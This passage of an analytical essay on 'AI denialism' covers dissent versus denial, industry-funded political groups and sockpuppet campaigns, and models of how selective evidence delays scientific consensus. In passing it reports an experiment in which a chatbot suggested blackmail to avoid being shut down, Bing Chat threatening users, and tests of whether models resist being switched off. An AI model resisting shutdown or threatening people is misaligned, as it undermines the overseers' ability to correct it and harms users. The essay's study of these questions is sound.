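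Very few people who dismiss warnings of extinction by AI would meet all four of Biddle and Leuschner's conditions. The consequences of wrongly dismissing a real threat to humanity would be severe, and AI companies' shareholders would bear most of the cost of a needless restriction, while everyone would bear the danger. But researchers have no established standards for evidence about extinction, so dissenters can hardly violate them. They do have standards for narrower questions, such as whether a company's safety test measured what the company claimed. A dissenter who faked such a test to protect a product could meet all four conditions.

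De Melo-Martín and Intemann's warning about silencing critics is especially relevant here. If safety researchers had treated Narayanan and Kapoor as deniers in 2025, they would have lost two people who now offer detailed proposals for controlling agents. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) compares attending a conference on advanced AI as a sceptic to sitting through another faith's service, which suggests that some critics already feel unwelcome.

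### Hard cases

Guerrero-Saade sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council and calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi". The tie is relevant, but it isn't one of the five features of denial, and he is contradicting OpenAI's chief executive. His reference to "a certain childish style of thinking" is an insult and adds nothing to his argument.

LeCun's interest is more direct. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models and calls language models a dead end, so his company stands to gain if investors agree. His technical claims still count as dissent, because other researchers can test them. In his interview with Forlini, however, he also called Dario Amodei "deluded" and "crazy", and said that people in AI labs who believe in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good, partly by preventing human extinction) suffer from "paranoia". Attacking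 experts' sanity instead of their arguments is part of the denialism Diethelm and McKee describe, so a single interview can contain both dissent and denial.

Bender denies AI's abilities but not its harms, and she questions whether "AI" is a coherent thing. The business professor Ethan Mollick has asked critics to help design the hardest possible tests of AI's abilities, but Bender refuses because she doesn't think it is her job to test companies' products for them. Her refusal is reasonable, and she can reject the term "AI" without rejecting evidence. But a critic who runs no tests has to accept good results from people who do, or explain what is wrong with those results.

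Gebru came closer to denial when someone asked her to debunk an account of the Hugging Face attack. She answered that she had not spent decades on research "to talk about the Cookie Monster not being real". The Nation calls the account overly anthropomorphic, so she had a fair objection to make. But the attack was real, and researchers had documented it in a 91-page report. A single post is weak evidence of how she treats the subject in general.

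In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the historian and advocate Bregman compares sceptics on the left to climate deniers. He mishandles some contrary evidence but handles some of it well. For example, he responds to a widely shared finding that 95 per cent of corporate AI trials fail by noting that the figure includes the 80 per cent of companies that never ran a trial. The 5 per cent that succeeded are therefore a quarter of the 20 per cent that tried.

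His essay mostly engages with its opponents, but parts of it rely on faulty logic and selective evidence. He accuses sceptics of moving the goalposts, first calling AI a parrot and later a financial bubble, but the people who said these things were mostly different people. He says that Noam Chomsky, Bender and Gebru were convinced that AI progress would soon stall, yet the phrases he quotes from them concern whether the machines think. He claims that "AI capabilities" in general double every three months, but the measurement he bases this on covers only the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. He adds that if the AI boom turns out to be a bubble, that will not count against him either, because bubbles build infrastructure.

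### The quarrel over "AI denialism"

Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, helped to popularise the label with his Big Think essay "The rise of AI denialism". He argued that people dismiss AI as a bubble because they fear losing their "cognitive supremacy" to machines, and that society has therefore entered denial, the first of the five stages of grief. He thinks this denial makes it harder to prepare for AI agents that will soon be part of everyone's daily life and able to influence people.

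Bender answered in January 2026 that Rosenberg was arguing with unnamed "pundits" and "influencers". She thinks the word "denialism" makes opponents of AI look afraid or badly informed, when many of them understand the technology and are fighting it. They include artists who object to the use of their work and activists who oppose data centres. She has a good point, since people who organise against a technology's arrival can't be denying that it is coming. Her answer doesn't settle whether Rosenberg's forecast is right.

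Richard Stevens makes a more precise objection in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*. He distinguishes denial, a psychological reaction to something unpleasant, from denialism, the systematic rejection of established facts. Rosenberg describes denial but calls it denialism. The distinction is sound, though Stevens may have his own reasons to dislike the term, since he is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which disputes the scientific consensus on evolution.

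Writers also disagree about what the supposed deniers deny. Rosenberg says it is mainly the prospect that AI agents will soon be everywhere. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, finds denialism in the mainstream press, starting with articles that portray chatbots as incompetent. The Nation applies "AI risk deniers" to people who dismiss reports of danger. Bregman uses "the left's version of climate denial" for people who want to stop AI by blocking data centres, though some of them presumably fear AI more than he does.

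Some claims about advanced AI have much stronger evidence than others. Anyone can check that AI models write working software, which isn't possible for a forecast that they will kill everyone. A writer who uses "denial" for doubt about either claim makes the forecast seem as well established as the models' ability to write software.

Diethelm and McKee reserve "denialism" for tactics that create the appearance of a debate where there is none, in order to reject something on which scientists agree. AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction, so on this definition nobody can yet be a denialist about it. If we define denial by a person's methods instead, the word can apply before experts agree, but many readers will still take it to mean that the facts are settled.

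It is therefore clearer to apply the word "denial" to particular arguments and to name the claim being rejected. Someone who insists that OpenAI invented the attack on Hugging Face is denying a documented event, while someone who explains why they think extinction is very unlikely is dissenting from an estimate.

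## Who organises opposition to the warnings, and by what methods?

Technology investors and executives run the best-funded campaigns against AI regulation in the United States, but their advertisements often don't mention AI. Attacks on the warnings themselves come mostly from politicians, commentators and social media accounts, and reporters have traced a few of those accounts to a campaign group.

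The risk researcher Seth Baum anticipated some of this opposition in his 2018 paper *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*. He called scepticism "politicised" when people voice it publicly for a purpose other than understanding the subject better. His main precedent was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted the idea that the science linking smoking to cancer was unsettled, to keep governments from regulating cigarettes. Opponents of climate policy later did the same with global warming.

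Baum thought AI companies might copy this strategy once regulation threatened their profits. He expected it to work unusually well, because nobody can settle a question about a machine that doesn't exist yet, and because many of the people best placed to judge the risk work for the companies that governments would regulate. He took no side on whether the sceptics were right. In 2018 he found only hints of politicised scepticism. The sceptics ran no advertising campaigns and, with few exceptions, did not attack the researchers they disagreed with.

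### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. It passes most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which appeals to Democrats, and American Mission, which appeals to Republicans. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of election filings, describes the network as a copy of one that the cryptocurrency industry built. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the crypto network raised a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who wanted regulation, and gave money to allies in both parties.

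Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told the Los Angeles Times that the group supports protecting consumers "without ceding America’s technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers" (*Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC*, 2026). Hunt accepts that AI can do some harm while disparaging the people who warn about it.

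Published totals for the group's funds differ by tens of millions of dollars. It raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, and reported another $25.2 million for the first three months of 2026 to the Federal Election Commission (2026). The sum, about $75 million, matches Citation Needed's total for the whole election cycle. But *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) gives $125 million, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the group claimed in April to have more than $140 million across its whole network.

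The larger figures probably include pledges. The filings show $50 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* repeats a New York Times report that Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million in September 2026. If the network had already counted that donation, it would explain half the gap between $75 million and $125 million.

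Citation Needed finds that the network spent $37.3 million on 50 races. It spent half of this supporting Republicans, 28 per cent supporting Democrats, and the remaining $8.2 million opposing one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, was running for Congress and lost his primary in June.

Bores also had well-funded supporters. Sledge calculates that Leading the Future and its rival, Public First, which favours AI regulation, together spent $21.3 million for or against him. Public First's side therefore probably spent about $13 million on the race, well over what Leading the Future spent against him.

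Some of the network's payments are hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an Intercept finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this breaks the disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

OpenAI says it has no affiliation with Leading the Future and that Brockman gave his money in a personal capacity. The newsletter Obsolete gives several reasons to doubt this. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped to set up the group, though he says he is no longer involved in its decisions. In June the director of its sister organisation, Build American AI, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a reporter. OpenAI denied this. Congressional staff reportedly treat the group's wishes as OpenAI's. This evidence does not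 prove that OpenAI directs the group, but the $25 million from Brockman, OpenAI's president, helps explain why people in Washington assume it does.

### Groups that do not name their donors

Build American AI is a non-profit that runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors. Leading the Future gave it $5 million in 2025, according to NOTUS. Johnston (2026) describes Alliance for the Future as another group that opposes regulation and keeps its donors secret.

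The non-profit Innovation Council Action launched in March 2026 with plans to spend $100 million on the midterm elections. Its founder, Taylor Budowich, had been a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's White House. Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* reports that the group intended to support candidates who favour deregulation and had ranked members of Congress by how closely they follow Trump's AI agenda.

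Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found in June that an associated political committee had closed and that the group's promotional YouTube video had 15 views. The group replied that earlier reports of its spending were accurate and had nothing to do with that committee. By November the $100 million had still not appeared in any public record, according to Hashim (2026) in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*. He also found that two of the group's three directors are executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm of David Sacks, who was Trump's White House AI adviser and still chairs his council of science advisers. Craft said that it is not a donor and that its staff may sit on boards in a personal capacity.

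| Group | Known funders | Known money | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | About $75 million raised | One national framework for AI |
| Build American AI | Leading the Future; others undisclosed | $5 million received in 2025 | Public support for the AI industry |
| Innovation Council Action | Undisclosed | $100 million promised, no election spending found | Trump's AI agenda and deregulation |
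| Meta's super PACs | Meta | $65 million | Pro-AI candidates in state elections |
| Public First Action | Anthropic ($40 million); others undisclosed | $80 million raised | More government oversight of AI |

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors and compares them with spending by oil and drug companies. The total includes Anthropic's donations in favour of regulation, so it does not measure opposition to the warnings.

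### Opposing a law and denying a danger

A rough way to separate opposition to regulation from denial of risk is to ask whether someone who believed the warnings could make the same argument. A person who fears extinction could still prefer one national law to 50 state laws, or think a particular bill would do more harm than good, but could not call that fear a hoax.

Leading the Future's official position clearly passes this test, and the test doesn't apply to most of its advertising. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for or against candidates. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Democrat in Utah who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Neither mentioned AI. Public First's committees did the same, with messages for or against Trump depending on the audience.

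These advertisements are a poor match for the tobacco strategy because they put pressure on politicians rather than telling viewers that the science of AI risk was unsettled. A legislator who saw $8.2 million spent against Bores may decide not to write an AI bill, whatever she thinks about superintelligence.

The clearest denial by an organised group comes from Innovation Council Action. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found pages on the group's website, later taken offline, that called concerns about job losses, data centres' energy use and AI safety "hoaxes". The evidence is thin, since the group may have removed the pages before many people saw them, and "safety" covers much more than extinction. Innovation Council Action also has no election spending on record, while the group with tens of millions of dollars rarely mentions the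 risk in its advertisements.

Baum's prediction has therefore partly come true. Companies and investors spend heavily to avoid regulation, but he expected them to do so mainly by spreading doubt about the risk. He also thought some might express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for the environment. Anthropic fits neither description well, because it expresses concern and also funds campaigns for regulation.

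### Paid videos and fake opponents

Build American AI has used less open methods. A marketing agency working for it offered the journalist Taylor Lorenz money to promote its message, and she reported on the campaign in WIRED in May 2026. Obsolete quotes her account, which says that agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. The message is an argument for developing AI quickly and does not deny that AI is dangerous. Viewers might have judged it differently if they had known who was paying for it.

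A week earlier, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors the AI industry, had reported that Build American AI was paying a contractor whose AI-generated "journalists" attacked the industry's critics. Leading the Future did not deny that the fake journalists existed, but said that an outside supplier had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract.

In *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston also linked Build American AI to two X accounts that pretended to be enemies. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI, while "Jonathan Doomer" claimed to have quit his job to warn the world. Both began posting about AI on the same day in October 2025, around the time the group started campaigning in public. "Jonathan Doomer" posted a picture of an assault rifle, compared Sam Altman to a murderous caterpillar, and boasted of mailing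 dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres' cooling systems.

If the link is right, someone on the industry's side invented a violent opponent while people associated with the super PAC were blaming this kind of language for attacks on Altman's home. That is worse than inventing an ordinary supporter. It is also denial by the definition used here, because a made-up extremist is no evidence of whether the warnings are true. But readers can't tell how many people the two accounts reached, and a single stunt is weak evidence about the rest of the network's work.

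Johnston contributed to most of these findings, and his organisation, the Midas Project, also compiled the evidence Hashim cites that paid influencers may have spread Innovation Council Action's videos. These findings are therefore less independent of each other than they appear. Lorenz's account of the TikTok offers deserves the most confidence because she received one herself.

### Ten thousand posts after a resignation

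A wave of attacks on AI safety advocates followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an analysis published in the online publication Model Republic, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was behind the attacks.

He used AI tools to search X for keywords, collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included portraying effective altruism as a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR (a non-profit that tests AI systems) and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine predated the resignation and increased sharply just after it.

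Johnston concludes that an overlapping network of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives produced and amplified much of the backlash. He names Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Alliance for the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. He also names frequent posters with no known ties to the industry, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and the left-wing commentator Jim Stewartson, who thinks the fears are industry hype.

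The analysis is good evidence that these organisations took part. It can't show what share of the backlash they were responsible for, because Johnston looked for accounts that promoted the attacks and then examined their connections. He would presumably have found fewer connections if he had looked mainly for obscure accounts. To estimate the industry's share, he would need a random sample of all the critical posts from those weeks.

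The simultaneous rise is also weak evidence of coordination. Millions of people saw Coxon's message at once, so critics who had never spoken to each other would have started posting at the same time. Posts that praised Coxon would no doubt show the same jump. Payments, shared drafts, or the same unusual phrase appearing in several accounts before anyone had published it would be stronger evidence. The overlap of people is also stronger evidence than the timing, since Sacks endorsed Innovation Council Action, which has two of his firm's executives on its board and circulates videos of him.

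The nine categories also mix attacks on people, such as calling a movement a cult, with ordinary policy arguments, such as saying that courts can already punish careless companies. Even a person terrified of AI could make the argument about courts. Counting both kinds as parts of one backlash makes the denial look larger than it was.

Johnston is open about his suspicions and accepts that the groups warning about AI are also well funded and deserve scepticism. But Hashim describes the Midas Project as an advocacy group, so its findings call for the same caution as a study of tobacco lobbying by an anti-smoking charity. The facts may well be right, but someone without a stake should repeat the count.

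### Trump's "hoax" posts

Trump, the most powerful person to dismiss the warnings, did so in his own posts rather than through a super PAC. He published the "hoax" posts on 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. RTL Today reports that he also compared the fears to the investigation of his links with Russia and called opponents of AI "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the country already had one.

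ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes the one post that resembles an argument, in which Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The question is reasonable, and one possible answer is that they believe the danger is real. Trump's explanation was instead a "SICK conspiracy" that he said pleased only China.

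Later that day he was milder. Speaking by phone to the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, he repeated that "the whole thing is a hoax" but added that "we have to be a little bit careful" and act prudently, without stopping an industry (CBN, *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*). He also claimed in his posts that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Someone who thought AI was harmless would have no reason to urge care or intervene. He probably believes that AI poses some risks but that the talk of extinction is false, which is a common opinion, though he gave no reasons for it.

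The posts are denial by the tests described earlier, since they respond to a warning by alleging a plot. It is less clear whether they belong to an organised effort. Innovation Council Action had used the word "hoaxes" on its hidden pages in March, and its founder had worked in Trump's White House. But Trump had called climate change a hoax long before the group or the chatbots existed, so he probably didn't need anyone to suggest the word. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chip sales would suffer in an AI slowdown, agreed with him by phone that day that there was too much alarmism about AI.

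### The money behind the warnings

Opponents say that the warnings, too, have been paid for. Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the safety movement, accuses its members of posing as neutral experts while seeking an "AI cartel" in which a few large companies and their friends control the technology. Vice President JD Vance has suggested that the companies' request for regulation could be a "Trojan horse".

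Much of the factual part is true. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. That is several times what Leading the Future has raised. The money also paid to train people who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Two of the most influential donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic, whose founders promised to be more careful than their rivals.

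The safety groups now recruit content creators as well:

- The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, supported experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60 per cent of their output in that time dealt with AI's effects on society.
- ControlAI, a British non-profit, paid for a YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views and sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science programme that drew 1.8 million. All the videos on its own channel had drawn about 8,000.
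- The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

Some of the advice these creators exchange falls short of scientific standards because it encourages selective use of evidence, which is a fault on either side of the debate. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the fellows how he had rescued one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, picking a more frightening detail from deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

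Anthropic's political donations raise similar questions. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave to Public First Action, the non-profit behind the Public First network, on condition that the money not go to elections. Receiving $40 million for other work still lets the non-profit spend more of its remaining money on campaigns, which weakens the condition. Koltai found that the non-profit had passed about $24 million to its three super PACs. Amodei gave $1 million himself, and his executives and employees supplied much of what one of those super PACs raised in the spring, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026) reports that the non-profit has also announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards.

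On the available figures, the two networks are about the same size, and neither non-profit has to name all its donors. The two sides differ more in their use of undercover methods. There are no reports of a safety group inventing a fake opponent, though reporters such as Johnston have mostly investigated the other side.

Whether Anthropic gains from regulation depends on which companies the rules cover. Suppose a law makes every developer pay $10 million a year for audits. That is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million, so the law would protect the big company from competition. If the law applies only to the few most capable models, the big company bears the cost and the start-up pays nothing. Andreessen Horowitz has billions of dollars in AI start-ups, so it has its own reason to oppose the first kind of law. Trump's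 complaint that the rules would bankrupt the leading companies is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the same rules would hand them the market.

Other critics argue that talk of superintelligence serves AI companies whether or not any law follows. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, who wrote in Noema that the "loudest prophets of superintelligence" are the people building it. He worries that once people accept the technology as inevitable, they will stop asking whether anyone should build it.

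Anthropic replies that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticises its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates do not raise the alarm to help the companies. But he saw a real risk that many advocates are "too cozy" with the companies and shy away from proposals that would hurt them.

The donors' money could have distorted expert opinion without anyone lying. If philanthropists mainly fund research by people who already worry about extinction, there will be more such researchers, and their agreement will be weaker evidence. This is a good reason to give less weight to a count of safety specialists, but a weaker reason to discount the letter from fellows of the Royal Society or the AI Impacts surveys, which went to people who had published at general AI conferences.

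People don't always agree with their sponsors. Green, whose programme ControlAI paid for, said in a statement that he takes all these views seriously but leans towards thinking "it’s silly to think AI would kill us".

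## How can organised denial weaken or delay a consensus?

Organised denial can slow agreement among scientists and keep the public from learning of it, even if nobody fakes any evidence. Most of what researchers know about this comes from tobacco and climate change, where industries and their allies fought findings that scientists could test by measurement. Nobody can measure the chance of extinction by AI in the same way, so some methods of denial apply to AI much better than others.

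### Passing on only the unfavourable studies

In December 1953, after newspapers had reported that cigarette tar gave mice cancer, the heads of six US tobacco companies agreed to use scientific research to counter such findings. Their new research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised studies that suited the industry and questioned the others. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) asked whether sharing genuine studies selectively could mislead people by itself. This is hard to tell from the historical record, because smoking was also popular among doctors and legislators, and the companies gave money to politicians.

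They therefore built a computer model, which works like this:

1. Scientists compare two treatments. Treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, say 55 per cent of the time, but the scientists don't know whether it is better or worse than A.
2. In each round, every scientist who favours B tries it a fixed number of times and shares the results with colleagues. They all revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
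3. Policymakers run no tests and start out sceptical of B. They hear from some of the scientists and update in the same way.
4. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policymakers only those that make B look worse.

Accepting that B is better stands for accepting that smoking kills. In many runs, the scientists became certain that B was better while the policymakers became almost certain that it was not, even though every result the policymakers received was real.

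A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose a treatment works either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and an official thinks the two rates equally likely. Each study consists of ten trials. Every success multiplies her odds on 60 per cent by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every failure divides them by 1.5, so a study with *k* successes multiplies the odds by 1.5^(2*k* − 10). The true rate is 60 per cent, and the official reads three typical studies with six successes each. A lobbyist then sends her genuine studies with only four successes each.

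| Studies the official has read | Odds in favour of 60% | Her credence in 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Three with six successes | 1.5⁶, or 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| The same three and one with four successes | 1.5⁴, or 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| The same three and three with four successes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The same three and five with four successes | 1.5⁻⁴, or 0.2 to 1 | 16% |

The lobbyist can easily find such studies. When the true rate is 60 per cent, about 17 per cent of honest ten-trial studies have four successes or fewer, which is about five studies in 30. If the official read all 30, she would typically end up with odds of tens of billions to one in favour of the truth.

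Small studies help the lobbyist because chance affects them more. If scientists divide the same 300 trials into three studies of 100, each study has less than a 2 per cent chance of fewer than 50 successes, and the lobbyist has about a 95 per cent chance of having nothing to send. Weatherall and colleagues found the same pattern in their model. They also found that adding scientists can make matters worse if policymakers still listen to only a few, because the extra scientists produce more misleading results for the propagandist to share. Policymakers did better when they consulted more scientists or when the difference between the treatments was large.

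The official in this example doesn't consider why those five studies reached her. If she knew that the lobbyist would send only unfavourable results whatever the truth was, she should give them much less weight. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers could adjust for this, but real propagandists are hard to spot because many present themselves as credentialed scientists, and some do have the credentials. The model strengthens the historians' case by showing that selective sharing could have delayed action on tobacco, though it can't prove that it did.

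Selective sharing can't work in this form on extinction, because there are no repeated trials to choose from. It could work on narrower questions, such as whether AI models try to avoid being switched off or whether safety tests catch dangerous abilities, because researchers run many small tests on these questions and get mixed results. An AI company's lobbyist could share only the tests in which models behaved well, and a campaigner only those in which they misbehaved. The arithmetic is the same in both directions, since 17 per cent of studies would have six or more successes if the true rate were 40 per cent.

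### Influencing which studies exist

An industry can also pay for its own research and publish only the convenient results. In the most extreme case that Weatherall and colleagues describe, a propagandist who can afford 1,000 trials runs 1,000 studies of one trial each and reports only the failures. But they think sharing other people's results is often the better strategy, because it costs less and readers are less likely to dismiss the studies as company propaganda.

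A subtler method is to fund honest scientists whose methods already favour the industry. Industry-funded researchers once tested a class of heart drugs by checking whether they reduced irregular heartbeats, and found that they worked very well. Researchers without industry funding later counted deaths and found that the drugs substantially increased them. Companies can also fund sound research on a different danger. The tobacco committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, and the tobacco companies could use his finding to draw attention away from cigarettes.

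Technology companies have a further advantage because they own most of the data about their products. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, compare this to a world in which only oil companies could see how fossil fuels affect the climate. They also show how the choice of statistical standard can affect what a company reports. Meta's researchers accepted results with *p* below 0.1 when they measured the benefits of its platform for well-being. In a joint study of the 2020 US election, researchers found 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform. The *p*-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 once they corrected for the number of outcomes tested. They therefore did not count the effect as significant, although it would have met the 0.1 threshold used for benefits. The correction was good practice,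 so the fault lies in the looser standard for benefits.

This method carries over to AI better than any other. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. It also cites a finding that most academic computer scientists have worked for large technology companies or taken money from them. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

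AI safety tests may have the same weakness as the heartbeat studies. Casper and colleagues cite a review that found that many tests meant to measure whether a model is harmless mostly reflected how capable it was. A company that preferred such tests could report, without lying, that its models were becoming safer when they were mainly becoming more capable.

### A minority that no evidence can move

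Some opponents will not change their minds whatever the evidence. Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019), in *Influence and seepage*, simulated how such people affect scientists and the public. They gave 1,000 simulated scientists the real record of global temperatures from 1950 to 2017, and each scientist began with a 1 per cent credence in climate change. Every year the scientists calculated the recent warming trend and updated their beliefs, then updated them five more times as they heard about other scientists' trends. Most used the last 15 years of data, but the contrarians used only the last three and subtracted 0.015 degrees a year from any trend before interpreting it.

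Each update multiplies the odds of climate change by 10^(*β* − *S*), where *β* is the trend in degrees a year and *S* is the bias. If the world warms steadily by 0.02 degrees a year, an unbiased scientist multiplies the odds by about 1.05 with each update. Going from 1 to 99 per cent confidence requires multiplying the odds by 9,801, which takes about 200 updates, or 33 years. A contrarian needs about 800 updates, or 133 years. A fairly small bias can therefore keep someone unconvinced for a whole career, even if they correctly apply Bayes' rule to what they think they see.

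Lewandowsky and colleagues varied how many contrarians there were and how often the others heard from them. The contrarians delayed the consensus in eight of the nine versions but never prevented it. In the ninth, they made up 3 per cent of both the scientists and the voices, and they had almost no effect. That is the highest share of contrarians that surveys find among practising climate scientists. A noticeable delay required extra voices, such as bloggers and think tanks.

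The size of the delay is uncertain. The simulated scientists gave a contrarian's three-year trend as much weight as their own 15-year calculation, which real climatologists would not do, so the simulation may overstate the delay. But Lewandowsky and colleagues think the real effect could be larger, because the simulated scientists had no biases of their own.

The paper attributes the survival of the climate consensus to the temperature record, which contrarians could not influence. Without such evidence, a stubborn minority may be able to reverse a consensus as well as delay it. The paper cites theoretical work in which a committed 10 per cent can reverse a majority's opinion, and an experiment in which it took about 25 per cent. AI researchers have some independent evidence about what current systems do but very little about extinction. A minority certain that AI is harmless, or one certain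 that it will kill everyone, could therefore have more influence than climate contrarians had.

### Seepage

Scientists can adopt their opponents' framing even while arguing against them. Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Seepage* (2015), gave this effect its name. By their definition, seepage has occurred if scientists take up language or assumptions from outside their field, or from a few dissenters within it, and depart from their own earlier conventions without a good reason. *Seepage*, a summary on the website Shaping Tomorrow's World, lists three psychological causes:

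- **Stereotype threat.** Scientists whom critics call alarmists may play down a danger to avoid fitting the description.
- **Pluralistic ignorance.** If a minority gets a lot of attention, members of the majority may wrongly think that few people agree with them, and keep quiet.
- **The third-person effect.** People think propaganda influences others more than themselves, so they don't guard against it.

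The paper's main example is the supposed pause in global warming. Temperatures rose more slowly than usual for about a decade after 1998, and contrarians claimed that warming had stopped. Climate scientists disagreed, but they published more than 200 papers on the slowdown, and some described it as a challenge to the accepted theory. Scientists had made no comparable effort to study the unusually fast warming in the 15 years to 2007.

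Richard Betts of the UK's Met Office objected that scientists had studied short-term variation long before the slowdown in warming, and doubted that any of them saw the slowdown as a threat to the theory of greenhouse warming. Lewandowsky replied in *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"* by quoting papers that presented the slowdown as a problem for the theory. The quotations show how some scientists framed their work, but not why. A scientist may call something a puzzle because contrarians have made it famous, or because journal editors like puzzles. In 2019 Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledged that their earlier evidence was circumstantial. In their simulation, seepage during the slowdown was clear only when contrarians supplied at least 20 per cent of the messages scientists heard.

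Seepage is therefore plausible in climate science but not well established, and it would be even harder to detect in AI research. Climatologists conventionally judged warming over about 30 years, so an observer could notice when they departed from that practice. Researchers who study extinction risk have few settled conventions. One who switches from writing "extinction" to writing "catastrophe" may fear being called a doomer, or may want to include disasters that leave survivors.

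### Scientists' habit of understatement

Scientists may understate a danger even if nobody attacks them. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) compared the IPCC's projections with what happened in *Climate change prediction*. In 2001 the panel projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. None of the panel's projections had included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. However, the panel's first report projected more warming than followed, and its later temperature projections were about right.

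Brysse and colleagues think scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, a pattern they call "erring on the side of least drama". They also suggest fear of being accused of exaggeration makes this worse.

Some climate scientists disagree. RealClimate (2019), a blog written by climate scientists, argued that the examples show a preference for numbers over qualitative reasoning. On that view, the panel left out melting ice sheets because nobody could model them well, and it would leave out a danger that was hard to calculate whether or not it was dramatic. Alexis Berg, a Harvard researcher, told Science Feedback, a site where scientists review news articles, that climate scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. The evidence supports the claim that scientists underestimated particular effects,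 especially sea level rise, but not that the whole field badly understated the problem.

The same habit could affect AI researchers, who also learn to avoid claims they can't support and have no good way to calculate the most extreme risks. But some also have reasons to exaggerate, since dramatic claims can attract investors and donors. Brysse and colleagues could check the climate projections against tide gauges and satellites, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way, so it isn't yet possible to tell whether AI researchers as a group understate or overstate the risk.

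### False balance in the news

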